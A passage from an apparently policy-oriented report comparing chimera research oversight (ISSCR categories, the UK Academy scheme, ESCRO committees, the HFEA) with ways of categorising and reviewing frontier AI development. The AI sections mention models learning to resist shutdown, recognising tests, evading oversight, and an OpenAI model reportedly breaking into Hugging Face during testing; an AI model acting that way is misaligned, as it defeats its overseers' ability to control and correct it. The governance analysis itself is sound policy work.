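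The ISSCR places experiments in category 3B because there is broad international consensus that they have no compelling scientific purpose or are unethical. It describes no evidence that would change this. None of its examples of 3A research involves a chimera, so all the chimera experiments it bars are in 3B, the stricter category.

Even so, the society could revise a judgement of "not at all". Scientists may find a compelling purpose for an experiment that has none today, and people who agree now may later disagree. The ISSCR has already dropped its prohibition on growing human embryos past 14 days. Bans based on ethics are probably more secure than those based on a lack of scientific interest, but the guidelines don't specify which reason applies to which experiment.

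### The British categories of 2011

The Academy of Medical Sciences, a British body of leading medical researchers, published its own scheme in July 2011. Its working group had spent 18 months gathering evidence and had commissioned a public dialogue, according to an account published by PET. The group's chair, Martin Bobrow, said that most experiments needed no tighter regulation but that a few future ones could approach sensitive areas (Cheng, *UK scientists want human-animal tests monitored*, 2011). The government accepted the recommendations, and the Home Office, which licenses animal research, explained them in its *Guidance on the use of Human Material in Animals* (2016).

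Most experiments, such as giving mice human tumours or a human immune system, fall into the Academy's Category 1 and need only the usual licence for animal research. Category 2 experiments also need review by a national expert body. They include substantial changes to an animal's brain that might make it work more like a human brain, changes that give an animal distinctively human looks or behaviour, experiments that might produce working human eggs or sperm, and any addition of human genes or cells to a monkey or ape.

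Category 3 has three entries, which the Academy thought nobody should license for the time being:

- growing an embryo that mixes human and other primate cells past 14 days or the first signs of the primitive streak, unless there is persuasive evidence that the human cells will not cause sensitive changes in the fetus
- giving a monkey or ape so many human nerve cells that the expert body thinks it might behave like a human
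- breeding animals that have or may develop human eggs or sperm, if this could produce a human or hybrid embryo inside an animal

All of Category 3 resembles the ISSCR's 3A more than its 3B. The Academy wanted the expert body to review the list continuously, and described the kind of evidence that might justify an exception. For brain experiments, it suggested trying other species first, or giving primates gradually more human cells.

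The ISSCR sorts chimera experiments mainly by what the researcher does, while the Academy often sorts them by what the animal might become. It is easy to check whether someone put an embryo into a sow. A monkey's brain becoming more human-like is much closer to what people worry about, but someone has to predict it before the experiment starts.

British embryo law adds another boundary. An embryo that contains both human and animal DNA is legally a "human admixed embryo" if the human DNA predominates. The HFEA's licensing and the 14-day limit then apply, and nobody may place the embryo in a uterus. Anyone who creates such an embryo without a licence can go to prison. The law doesn't define "predominate", but a health minister told the House of Lords in 2008 that a researcher needs a licence if the embryo is meant to be mostly human, even briefly.

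### Sorting five experiments

Suppose a researcher wants to put human nerve cells into the brain of an adult mouse. The mouse has already been born, so the experiment falls in Category 1A of the ISSCR guidelines, and the animal research committee needs extra expertise. Nerve cells cannot become eggs or sperm, so the ban on breeding does not apply. The British scheme would normally put the experiment in Category 1, but in Category 2 if the cells might substantially change how the brain works.

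Next, she wants to inject human stem cells into a monkey embryo and keep the embryo in a dish. There is no pregnancy, so this is Category 1B and she need only report it. The ISSCR sets no day limit for such an embryo but allows it to be kept only for the minimum time the science requires. In Britain the same experiment would be in Category 2 because the host is a primate, and in Category 3 if it continued past day 14 without persuasive evidence that the human cells would not cause sensitive changes. The two schemes differ more on this experiment than on any of the other four.

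If a researcher puts human cells into a pig embryo and wants the piglet to be born, the experiment is in Category 2 because the embryo will develop in a sow. She would have to justify a full pregnancy and work up to it in stages. The British category would depend on where the human cells were likely to go. A piglet with a human pancreas might be in Category 1, but not if the cells could also change its brain substantially or form eggs or sperm.

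Pigs with some human cells have already been born. *Porcine xenotransplantation in the clinical era*, a 2026 review, describes researchers who injected human cells from umbilical cord blood or bone marrow into pig fetuses. They detected human cells in up to 21% of the piglets with one method and 51% with another. The injected cells can form far fewer tissues than pluripotent cells, so the experiment may fall outside Category 2, which covers only pluripotent cells and derivatives "with broad potential".

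The guidelines ban placing any chimeric embryo in an ape (Category 3B), whether the embryo is mostly human or mostly animal. The British scheme has no separate entry for apes, but if the embryo mixed human and ape cells, the pregnancy would soon reach the Academy's 14-day limit.

Finally, she wants to breed a male and a female mouse that both carry human germ cells. If human sperm met a human egg, a human embryo would begin to develop inside a mouse. The ISSCR puts this breeding in Category 3B and the Academy puts it in Category 3. The Academy's wording also covers a chimera that mates with an ordinary mouse, if a hybrid embryo could result. The ISSCR's 3B entry mentions only chimeras bred "to each other", although elsewhere the guidelines assume that such animals will not breed at all.

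A researcher might be able to avoid the ban on breeding by editing the human cells first. The 3B entry applies to cells with the potential to form eggs or sperm, and the Macau team deleted a gene that those cells need. The guidelines' wording would presumably allow two mice to mate if all their human cells had been edited this way.

### The moral concerns behind the categories

An animal's moral status is how much its interests count and what people may do to it. Many philosophers think this depends on the animal's mental abilities, such as whether it can feel pain, plan or be aware of itself. A pig with a human pancreas has the same mind as any other pig, so on this view it has the same moral status. A pig with a human-like mind would have a different status, and laboratories would be doing things to it that nobody may do to a person.

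One objection is that a richer mind is a reason to treat such an animal well, not a reason never to create it. A richer mind isn't bad for a pig, but it would be wrong to keep that pig in a pen and kill it at the end of the study. However, a laboratory that makes the animal for a study will probably treat it as a laboratory animal unless somebody shows that it is something more, and nobody has a reliable test for that. It therefore makes sense to be careful before creating the animal.

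Another objection is that ordinary pigs and monkeys already feel pain and have complicated social lives. If mental abilities are what matter, it seems odd to worry about slightly increasing a chimera's abilities while experimenting freely on ordinary animals. I think this objection is sound, but it supports stricter rules for all animal research, not looser rules for chimeras.

So far there is little sign of human-like minds in chimeras. In one experiment, human brain organoids drove rats to seek rewards, which shows that the human cells had joined the rats' brain circuits. Ye and colleagues suggest that this might mean human-like behaviour or mindsets, but rats seek rewards anyway, so the result doesn't show that the human cells made them think like people. The Stanford mice are a harder case because so much of their cortex is human. Pien Huang reported in *Mice with human brain cells offer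 a tool to study disease* (2026) that ethicists have asked whether people should treat them differently from other mice.

Human dignity is a vaguer concern. Some people feel that mixing human and animal cells degrades humanity as a whole, but it is hard to say who is wronged. *Will Human-Animal Chimeras Cause Moral Confusion?* notes that surgeons have put a gene-edited pig heart and pig kidneys into living people, and nobody thinks those patients lost their dignity. A more specific version of the argument is that trapping human abilities in a body that cannot use them would be an affront to dignity. That is a serious worry, but it is about harm to the chimera, so it is hard to separate from the argument about moral status.

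The percentage of human cells alone can't determine when an animal becomes too human, because a pig with an entirely human liver would trouble most people less than a pig with a much smaller amount of human tissue in its brain. *Ethical review key considerations for organoid applications in biomedical research*, another 2026 review, asks what proportion or degree of integration would cause an ethical crisis. It also points out that consent forms for cell donors rarely mention chimeras. Some donors might object to having their cells in a pig, whatever the percentage.

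Animal welfare raises more ordinary questions about pain, illness and how many animals researchers use. According to Ishii, an animal with several human organs makes it less clear how to apply the usual principles of replacing animals where possible, using fewer of them and reducing their suffering. One pig that grew three human organs might spare two other pigs but suffer more, and the principles don't settle whether that is better than using three pigs.

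Public unease is another concern. The "moral confusion" argument is that chimeras would blur the line between people and animals, leaving us unsure of our duties to either. But confusion is not always bad, since people sometimes need to rethink a line they have drawn in the wrong place. Researchers can also ask people whether chimeras confuse them. According to PET, most participants in the Academy's public dialogue did not see the research as very different from other animal research, and they worried mainly about animal welfare.

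The Academy still gave unease some weight. It would put an experiment to create a monkey with a human-looking face in Category 2, even though the monkey would have the same mind as any other monkey and might be healthy. Robin Lovell-Badge, who was in the working group, said scientists did not want to cause problems for the future by "overstepping the mark of what is publicly acceptable". That is a prudent reason to hold back, but it does not show that the experiment would be wrong.

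### Human cells in pigs and monkeys

Izpisua Belmonte's group at the Salk Institute in California carried out the first large test of human stem cells in pigs. The team injected three to ten human cells into each pig embryo and transferred 1,466 of these embryos to 41 sows (Wu, Platero-Luengo and colleagues, 2017, *Interspecies Chimerism with Mammalian Pluripotent Stem Cells*). Eighteen became pregnant. The team ended the pregnancies between days 21 and 28, about a quarter of the way to birth, and collected 186 embryos.

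The human cells carried a gene that made them glow. The team saw a glow in 67 of the embryos, and 50 of those were stunted, compared with 37 of the 119 embryos with no glow. The human cells may have disturbed the pigs' growth, or they may have survived more easily in embryos that were already failing. Among the 17 glowing embryos of normal size, the best results came from human cells in a state between the earliest kind of pluripotency and a later one. Even so, fewer than one in 100,000 of the embryos' cells were human, according to PET.

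The group suspected that human cells did badly in pigs partly because the two species are distantly related, so it turned to monkeys. With colleagues in Kunming, China, it put human stem cells into macaque embryos in dishes and published the results as *Chimeric contribution of human extended pluripotent stem cells to monkey embryos* (2021). Each embryo received 25 human cells six days after its creation, according to LabOnline's *Researchers create human–monkey chimeric embryos*. A day later the team found human cells in 132 embryos. After ten days 103 chimeric embryos were still developing, but by day 19 only three were left.

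The human cells did better than they had in pigs. The team also compared gene activity in the chimeric embryos with that in ordinary ones, and found that some signals between cells were stronger or new. It hoped to use this to improve chimeras in pigs, since nobody intends to grow organs for people in macaques. Izpisua Belmonte consulted regulators and independent bioethicists beforehand, according to the Salk Institute's *Chimeric tool advanced for wide range of regenerative medicine, biomedical research applications* (2021). The embryos never entered a uterus, so the experiment would be in Category 1B today. But the team kept some of them past day 14, so the British scheme would have put the experiment in Category 3 unless the team had persuasive evidence of safety.

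A Chinese team improved the results in pigs by disabling two genes that pigs need to make kidneys, so that human cells could form the organ instead. *Generation of a humanized mesonephros in pigs from induced pluripotent stem cells* (2023) describes the experiment. The team also gave the human cells two extra genes, one that makes them multiply and one that protects them from dying. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the team transferred 1,820 embryos to sows and recovered five normal ones, two at 25 days and three at 28.

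In those five, human cells made up at least half of the early kidney, or mesonephros. The team's institute put the highest share at 70% and said this was the first time anyone had grown a solid human organ inside another species (GIBH, *Researchers Grow Humanized Mesonephros Inside Pig Embryos for 28 Days*, 2023). Calling it a human organ is generous, because many of the cells were still pig cells and the permanent kidney later replaces the mesonephros. The success rate was also very low, at about one normal embryo in 364.

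At the ISSCR's annual meeting in June 2025, members of the same team reported a beating heart structure with human cells in a pig embryo that survived for 21 days, according to Shi Huang in the *South China Morning Post*. An American team at the meeting described mice with human cells in their intestines, livers and brains. PET covered both talks.

### Stopping to see where the cells have gone

In the Chinese pig embryos, some human cells had spread beyond the kidneys to the liver, the heart and the central nervous system, according to Sciworthy. Because human cells can spread this way, the ISSCR requires teams to approach birth in stages. They end some pregnancies at a time chosen in advance, measure how many human cells there are and where they have gone, and only then let other pregnancies go further.

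Glowing cells are easy to see, but dying cells and some healthy tissues also glow a little. Wu and colleagues therefore cut the embryos into thin slices, stained them with antibodies that stick to the human cells, and tested for a stretch of DNA that pigs do not have. These methods destroy the embryo, so a team cannot use them to check an animal that it allows to be born, and has to infer what that animal will be like from the embryos it examined.

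Five embryos is a small sample. If human cells reach the brain in one embryo out of ten, a team that examined five would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding no human cells in any of their brains and missing the problem. To bring that chance below 5%, the team would need to examine 29 embryos. At the Chinese team's success rate, producing 29 normal embryos would take more than 10,000 transfers.

An early check may also miss later changes, because human and animal cells multiply at different speeds. If the animal's cells divide even slightly faster, they can crowd out the human cells, so an early measurement of the human share would be too high for later stages. If the human cells have the advantage, perhaps because researchers added genes to help them survive, it could be too low.

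The Macau experiment went through the stages as far as birth. For this part, Ye and colleagues turned their edited stem cells into a more specialised type that mostly forms bone, cartilage and similar tissues. They injected these cells into mouse embryos with a skeletal defect and examined some of the fetuses at 16 days. The human cells had partly corrected the skeleton, and the team found no human cells in the brain, spinal cord or gonads. The team then let other chimeras be born and examined them one and seven days after birth. These pups looked and behaved like ordinary newborn mice. Most of their human DNA was in the bones and almost none was in the brain. They had less human DNA on day seven than on day one.

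No team has taken pluripotent human cells that far in pigs. The published kidney and early pig experiments ended within four weeks. Izpisua Belmonte explained in RegMedNet's *Scientists create the first human—pig chimera in landmark study* that this was long enough to see how the cells mix but short enough to avoid ethical concerns about mature chimeras. But a four-week embryo can't show whether a human kidney would work in an adult, and Ye and colleagues complain that ending experiments early keeps researchers from finding out.

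Editing the cells could make later endpoints easier to justify. Besides the Macau method, *Interspecies Blastocyst Complementation and the Genesis of Chimeric Solid Human Organs* describes a way to switch on a gene that steers the injected cells towards organs such as the liver and pancreas. In tests, this significantly reduced the cells' contribution to other organs but did not eliminate it. A committee would still have to decide how many stray human cells in a pig's brain are too many, and the ISSCR guidelines do not give a number.

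## Could AI development be sorted into the same kinds of category?

AI companies mostly sort models by what they can do, and some proposals for government rules take the same approach. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, calls for official AI hazard levels like those for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories. Federal agencies would publish the levels, and the safeguards required at each, within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

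Placing a model on such a scale requires knowing how dangerous it is. The ISSCR's chimera categories mostly depend on what a researcher plans to do, so she can usually look up her category before starting work. The easiest way to see whether AI developers could do the same is to draft some categories and try them on particular projects.

### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below is an illustration, and no company or government uses it. It applies the ISSCR's five kinds of treatment to AI projects.

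| Category | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | Follow existing law and the organisation's own policies | Adapting a small open model for a narrow job |
| Report | Tell a specialised reviewer, who normally takes no further action | Training a model no larger than existing ones, with familiar methods |
| Approval | Get permission before starting, and stop for tests at agreed points | Pretraining a model larger than any before; using a new model to automate parts of AI research |
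| Not now | Wait until stated evidence or safeguards exist | Letting a model design and train its successor without human review |
| Not at all | Not do it | Training a system that no human is able to stop |

Suppose a hospital downloads a small open model and trains it on a few thousand letters so that it can summarise patients' notes. Ordinary rules seem enough, because the hospital knows which model it is starting from and what data it will add, and other people have probably tested the original model.

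But someone else could train the same model on virology papers, or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The categories would have to depend on data and purpose as well as size, and a person with bad intentions would lie about them. Even the lightest ISSCR category has a protection against this, because a scientist who puts human cells into an adult mouse still answers to an animal research committee. Nobody oversees a person training a downloaded model on a laptop.

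Pretraining a model larger than any before is much easier to sort. The company decides how many chips to use before it starts, and an inspector could check the figure. The company may not know how large its competitors' unpublished models are, but a regulator could collect those figures or set a fixed threshold. However, a company with better data might train a more capable model on fewer chips, and under this scheme it would only have to report doing so.

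Automating AI research could fall into one of two categories, depending on how much of the work people still do. The blogger Manton Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, accepts AI as a tool for building models but not a runaway loop that accelerates without review. Under the illustrative scheme, using AI as a tool would require approval, while the runaway loop would not be allowed for now. A company knows in advance which of these it intends, but outsiders mostly can't tell.

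Even the company may lose track of which category its research falls into, because the work can shift one task at a time from using a model as a tool to having the model run the loop. A model writes the code for an experiment, then suggests the next experiment, and later reads the results and starts another run by itself. A human may still approve every run, but in ten seconds and without understanding it. The line is clearer in chimera research, where a pig embryo is either in a sow or not. Anthropic's 14-day wait partly avoids the problem because it covers any use, however small, of a new model to improve future models' capabilities.

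The last project, training a system that no human can stop, seems the easiest to prohibit when it is deliberate, because the developer knows what it is doing. But a system might also learn to resist being shut down even though its developer never wanted that, and then nobody could have put the project in the right category beforehand.

The ISSCR handles a similar problem by prohibiting an act. Researchers may not breed chimeras that could carry human eggs or sperm, and they can comply by keeping the animals apart. An AI rule could likewise forbid training a frontier model unless people have a tested way to stop the model without its cooperation. The developer could check this before training starts. The rule would be less reliable than separate cages, though, because a test on today's model may be weak evidence about a more capable one.

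### What a training plan leaves out

A chimera protocol names the cells, the host and the end point before the work starts. The plan for a training run can be just as exact about data, chips and methods, but it can't list the model's capabilities, which developers largely discover after training. A bill now before Congress would require companies to submit plans before development, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Officials reading those plans would have, at best, an informed guess about what the model will be able to do.

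Chimera researchers could reply that they couldn't predict their results either. The Chinese team that grew early human kidneys in pigs also found human cells in the central nervous system, where it hadn't meant to put them. Biologists responded to this kind of uncertainty by stopping at agreed points to check what had happened. So unpredictability alone doesn't rule out approving a project in advance, if the approval covers only the next stage.

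This is a good reply, but the biologists' uncertainty is narrower. They may not know how many human cells will reach a pig's brain, but they know to look there and that a stained cell is human. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but it's hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it is difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

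### Stopping a pregnancy and stopping a training run

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had something like regular stopping points. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post from that time, explains that the framework called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time effective computing power doubled. A hundredfold increase would therefore include at least six tests.

How far apart tests should be depends on how suddenly abilities appear. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions, which emerged over a fivefold increase in computing. A fivefold increase is a little more than two doublings, so a developer who tested at every doubling would have tested at least twice while the ability was growing. An ability that emerged over a 1.5-fold increase could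 appear in full between two tests.

AI developers have one advantage over chimera researchers, which is that they can save a copy of a half-trained model, test it for as long as necessary, and resume training exactly where it stopped. Chimera researchers have to destroy the embryos they examine and then infer what the sibling embryos are like. However, a model may recognise that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with embryos.

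The bigger difference is that a dangerous AI model still exists after its development stops. When a team ends a pig pregnancy at four weeks, the embryo can't hurt anyone, and it never developed enough to have a human-like mind. Biologists can choose a safe day because they know the order in which a pig develops. A test can find a dangerous ability in an AI model only after the model has it, and anyone who steals the weights gets that ability too. OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical level has this weakness, because a model would already have reached that level.

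A rule closer to the biologists' practice would stop a training run whenever the next stage could plausibly produce the dangerous ability. But developers are bad at forecasting abilities. They could allow a wide margin for error, but they would then stop many runs that would have been harmless.

OpenAI used something like the staged approach in August 2026. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held its largest planned run for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A chimera team does much the same when it examines some embryos before letting other pregnancies continue. But the examined embryos are the same kind as those that go on to birth, whereas a small training run differs from a large one in scale, which is one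 of the things that give models new abilities.

### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries, where companies use them to justify deploying a system. An AI model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, so a safety case made only at deployment may come too late. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) therefore argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development.

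OpenAI adopted a version of this idea for reinforcement learning in its guidelines of 28 September 2026. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the approval is meant to work:

1. The training team sets out its argument that the run is safe.
2. A colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
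3. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. If someone later finds a problem that could undermine the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

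Leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them and expected to revise them.

The last step most resembles chimera research, because approval lasts only as long as the evidence for it. The guidelines also ask for a way to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models' work, according to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. This is similar to the search for stray human cells, because the misaligned model's output may have shaped other models and someone has to find out which ones.

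However, the guidelines concern reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pretraining. They would not by themselves require a safety case before a company pretrained a model larger than any before it, whereas the illustrative scheme would require approval at that point.

It is also hard to argue that something is safe before it exists. OpenAI says it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability. Engineers can calculate much of how an aircraft will behave before anyone builds it. An AI company can more honestly argue that it would notice a dangerous ability in time and stop. That argument would depend on its tests and its willingness to act on them, much as approval of a chimera experiment depends on the stopping points rather than on a promise about where the cells will go.

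The procedure also needs people who feel free to object. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals and OpenAI's handling of them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, a colleague assigned to write a dissent report might soften it.

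### From research to staff to the public

OpenAI also reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Like transferring an embryo to a sow, these steps are observable, and nobody needs to measure a model's intelligence to know whether employees have started using it. They are therefore good points for a review, perhaps better than a capability threshold, which a model can cross without anyone noticing.

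These categories are less able to prevent harm in AI development than in chimera research. A review before an embryo is transferred happens before most of the harms people fear, but an AI model can do damage while it is still being researched. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a review before staff use would have come too late to prevent it.

Legal requirements give limited help with the earlier stages. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy Californian and European rules. The framework's risk process applies to models the company has released. In some cases it also covers models used only inside the company, for risks that arise when a model evades oversight.

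### "Not now" and "not at all" in Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to put AI projects into prohibited categories. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The ban and the pause nearly match the ISSCR's categories of "not at all" and "not now". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress, although several employees of AI companies supported it.

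The permanent ban covers less capable systems than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify. The definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is much closer to what the sponsors fear.

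The bill also bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include a system's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes Sanders's office as saying that the ban covers systems able to subvert shutdown commands. The bill would therefore clearly prohibit the last example in the illustrative scheme, the system that no human can stop.

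Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that companies already use systems with these traits. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own statement, in a press release, that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait, and can automate research to build smarter AI. Since nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the traits, a company might break the law just by keeping its current model.

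Supporters could accept this and say today's models are already too dangerous. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. Sanders and Casar also want the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests they expect some systems to remain in a safer form. But a list of precursors is supposed to warn of danger before it arises. If current products already have the traits, the list works as a ban on those products, and its sponsors would have to defend it as a ban.

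The primitive streak is also a precursor, and it is reliable because it appears before nerve cells in every normal embryo. The AI traits, by contrast, appear in no known order. Some have harmless forms. For example, a program that bluffs at poker deceives humans. The traits also come in degrees, so a model that doubles the speed of AI research may or may not "greatly accelerate" it.

Unpredictable training also makes the penalties harder to apply. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. A developer who starts a large run usually knows that the model might acquire one of the traits. If that counts as recklessness, the bill would deter nearly every frontier run, including those in which the developer stops to test at every stage. Some supporters may want that, but an explicit ban on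 the runs would be clearer.

Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. This is closer to the ISSCR's method because a law could define recursive self-improvement by what developers do. For example, it could forbid them to let a model start training its successor without human approval. According to Reason, the existing bill uses the term once and doesn't define it, so lawmakers would still have to write that definition.

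The permanent ban on superintelligence lacks the broad consensus behind the ISSCR's "not at all" category, since many people hope that very capable AI will cure diseases. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country but could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, until people understand regulation and alignment much better. That would, in effect, move superintelligence to the "not now" category.

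A system that nobody can stop is a better candidate for "not at all", because it is hard to think of a purpose that requires one. Someone might argue that people could safely give up the off switch once they had good reason to trust a system completely. But Altman and Brockman, leaders of OpenAI, warn in a passage Reece quotes that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

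## How do stem cell oversight committees work, and could similar bodies approve AI development?

Someone has to decide which category a project belongs in and reject projects that should not go ahead. In American stem cell research, committees at the scientists' own universities do most of this, while in Britain a national regulator does it. AI companies mostly judge their own projects, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine their work from the inside.

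### The American committees

The American committees were created to fill a gap in federal rules. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money, but that work escaped much of the oversight that comes with a federal grant. In April 2005 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published voluntary guidelines for embryonic stem cell research and asked every institution doing it to set up an Embryonic Stem Cell Research Oversight (ESCRO) committee.

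An ESCRO committee was supposed to review the scientific merit of proposals, check that they complied with the law and the guidelines, keep a register of projects and cell lines, and help train researchers. It had to include independent members of the public as well as experts in biology, assisted reproduction, ethics and law. The guidelines required its approval before anyone put human embryonic stem cells into an animal. They also ruled out putting such cells into monkey or ape blastocysts for the time being, a limit that the ISSCR has since relaxed for monkeys.

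California went further. Its voters had approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, and the state agency that distributed the money required its grantees to use such a committee. At least one member had to be a non-scientist neither employed nor paid by the institution, and another had to be a patient advocate.

The National Academies stopped updating their guidelines in 2010, after the National Institutes of Health issued rules for federally funded work without requiring ESCRO committees. The ISSCR's *2025 Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* still list these committees among the bodies well placed to review embryo research. But an institution may use an existing ethics or biosafety committee instead if that committee has the right expertise, and the ISSCR prefers one thorough review to several overlapping ones.

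### How a committee reviews a chimera protocol

Suppose a researcher wants to grow a human pancreas in a pig by blastocyst complementation, which means putting human stem cells into pig embryos that can't form a pancreas themselves. Under the ISSCR guidelines, she can ask the oversight committee for advice on which category her research falls into before she applies. She needs the committee's approval before she starts because the embryos will develop in a uterus.

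The committee first considers whether the experiment could answer the researcher's question and whether her team has the training to do it. This is partly an ethical matter, because a badly designed experiment uses up animals without producing useful knowledge. The committee also checks where the human cells came from and whether the donors gave proper consent.

She then has to explain why a less sensitive method will not do. A member might ask why she can't grow a rat pancreas in a mouse. She could reply that other scientists have already done it, and that it can't show whether human cells would survive in a pig. If asked why the embryos have to go into a sow, she could answer that a pig embryo in a dish does not live long enough to form a pancreas. She would find it harder to explain why the first piglets need to be born, so the committee would probably approve only the first few weeks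 of pregnancy.

The animal research committee reviews the same project for the welfare of the sows and fetuses, and the ISSCR wants the two reviews coordinated. If both committees approve, the researcher brings the results of each stage back to the stem cell committee before starting the next. If she has found human cells in several brains, the committee can refuse the next stage or ask her to edit the cells and start again.

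The ISSCR's rules for embryo models are more explicit about this kind of monitoring. A team must propose a time limit and report regularly to the committee during the experiment. The committee may consider an extension only if the team has kept it informed, and it may never approve an open-ended experiment.

### Who sits on the committee

The ISSCR requires the review to include:

- scientists or doctors with relevant expertise, including some who are not directly engaged in the research
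- ethicists who can interpret the moral arguments for and against it
- people who know the local laws and policies
- community members who do not work for the institution
- other specialists where the project needs them, such as geneticists

Members must disclose financial and non-financial conflicts of interest, and the committee must assess those conflicts and reduce or eliminate them as far as possible. The rule excludes people working on the project, but it is fairly loose, since it allows colleagues from the same department and sets no minimum share of outsiders.

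The community members are there to represent people other than scientists, but the ISSCR says they should be impartial and reasonably familiar with community standards and the needs of patients whom the research could help. Someone who opposes all such research would have trouble getting a seat. That may be sensible for a committee that has to apply rules, since a member who rejects the rules could only vote no. But it means the committee can't settle whether the public accepts chimera research in general.

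### The British regulator

In Britain, a scientist who wants to experiment on human embryos must get a licence for the project from the HFEA. By law, the HFEA can grant one only if the work is necessary or desirable for certain purposes, such as understanding infertility or serious disease, and if the project needs to use embryos. Outside experts comment on the application, inspectors visit the laboratory, and a licence committee decides. The licence lasts three years at most, and the scientist has to apply again to continue.

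The chair, the deputy chair and at least half of the HFEA's members must neither do embryo research nor provide fertility treatment. A scientist's employer has no say in the HFEA's decisions. Most of the HFEA's income comes from fees paid by fertility clinics, but clinics can't put pressure on it by threatening to switch to another regulator.

The HFEA's remit covers embryos that are human or mostly human. Research on a pig embryo with some human cells needs a Home Office animal research licence instead.

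For example, Kathy Niakan applied in September 2015 to edit the genes of human embryos. The HFEA announced its approval on 1 February 2016, on the condition that a research ethics committee also agreed before she began. It took much longer to decide on two teams' applications, made in November 2006, to create embryos from human cells and animal eggs. It held a public consultation before granting those licences in January 2008.

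### How well the committees perform

There is little direct evidence on this. No national register seems to record how many proposals ESCRO committees have refused, how long their reviews take or how much work they have.

The best evidence on consistency concerns animal research committees, which also handle much chimera work. The psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog collected three recent protocols from each of 50 American committees and had a second committee review each one independently. They reported in *Science* in 2001 that the committees agreed about as often as they would have by chance. The study is old and did not examine stem cell oversight, but ESCRO committees are just as local, and there is no obvious reason they would do much better.

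Even with good records, the number of refusals would be hard to interpret. A committee that never refuses anything may be lax, or researchers may have fixed or dropped their worst ideas after talking to it. The ISSCR encourages those early conversations, so a count of formal decisions will miss some of a committee's influence.

The committees may also lack independence. A university appoints the members and employs most of them, and it gains grants and prestige from the research they review. Still, a large university has hundreds of laboratories, so it loses very little if the committee refuses one chimera experiment.

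### Who reviews AI development

Several kinds of bodies now review frontier AI or might under a proposed law. They differ from stem cell committees mostly in whether they can refuse approval and when they act.

| Reviewer | Can it refuse? | Who pays it? | What does it see? | When does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stem cell committee | Yes | The researcher's institution | The protocol, then progress reports | Before and during the work |
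| HFEA | Yes, by law | Mostly the clinics it licenses | The application, records and laboratory | Before and during the work |
| A company's own safety board | Sometimes, but many boards only advise | The company | Potentially everything | Before release, and sometimes before training |
| External reviewers under Anthropic's policy | No | The policy bars financial interests but does not mention fees | The Risk Report, almost unredacted | After the company has decided |
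| Embedded evaluators | No | METR took no payment from Anthropic | Internal data, tools and staff | During the work |
| Evaluators under Anthropic's draft bill | No, but they must report imminent risks | The developer may | The developer and its models | From time to time |

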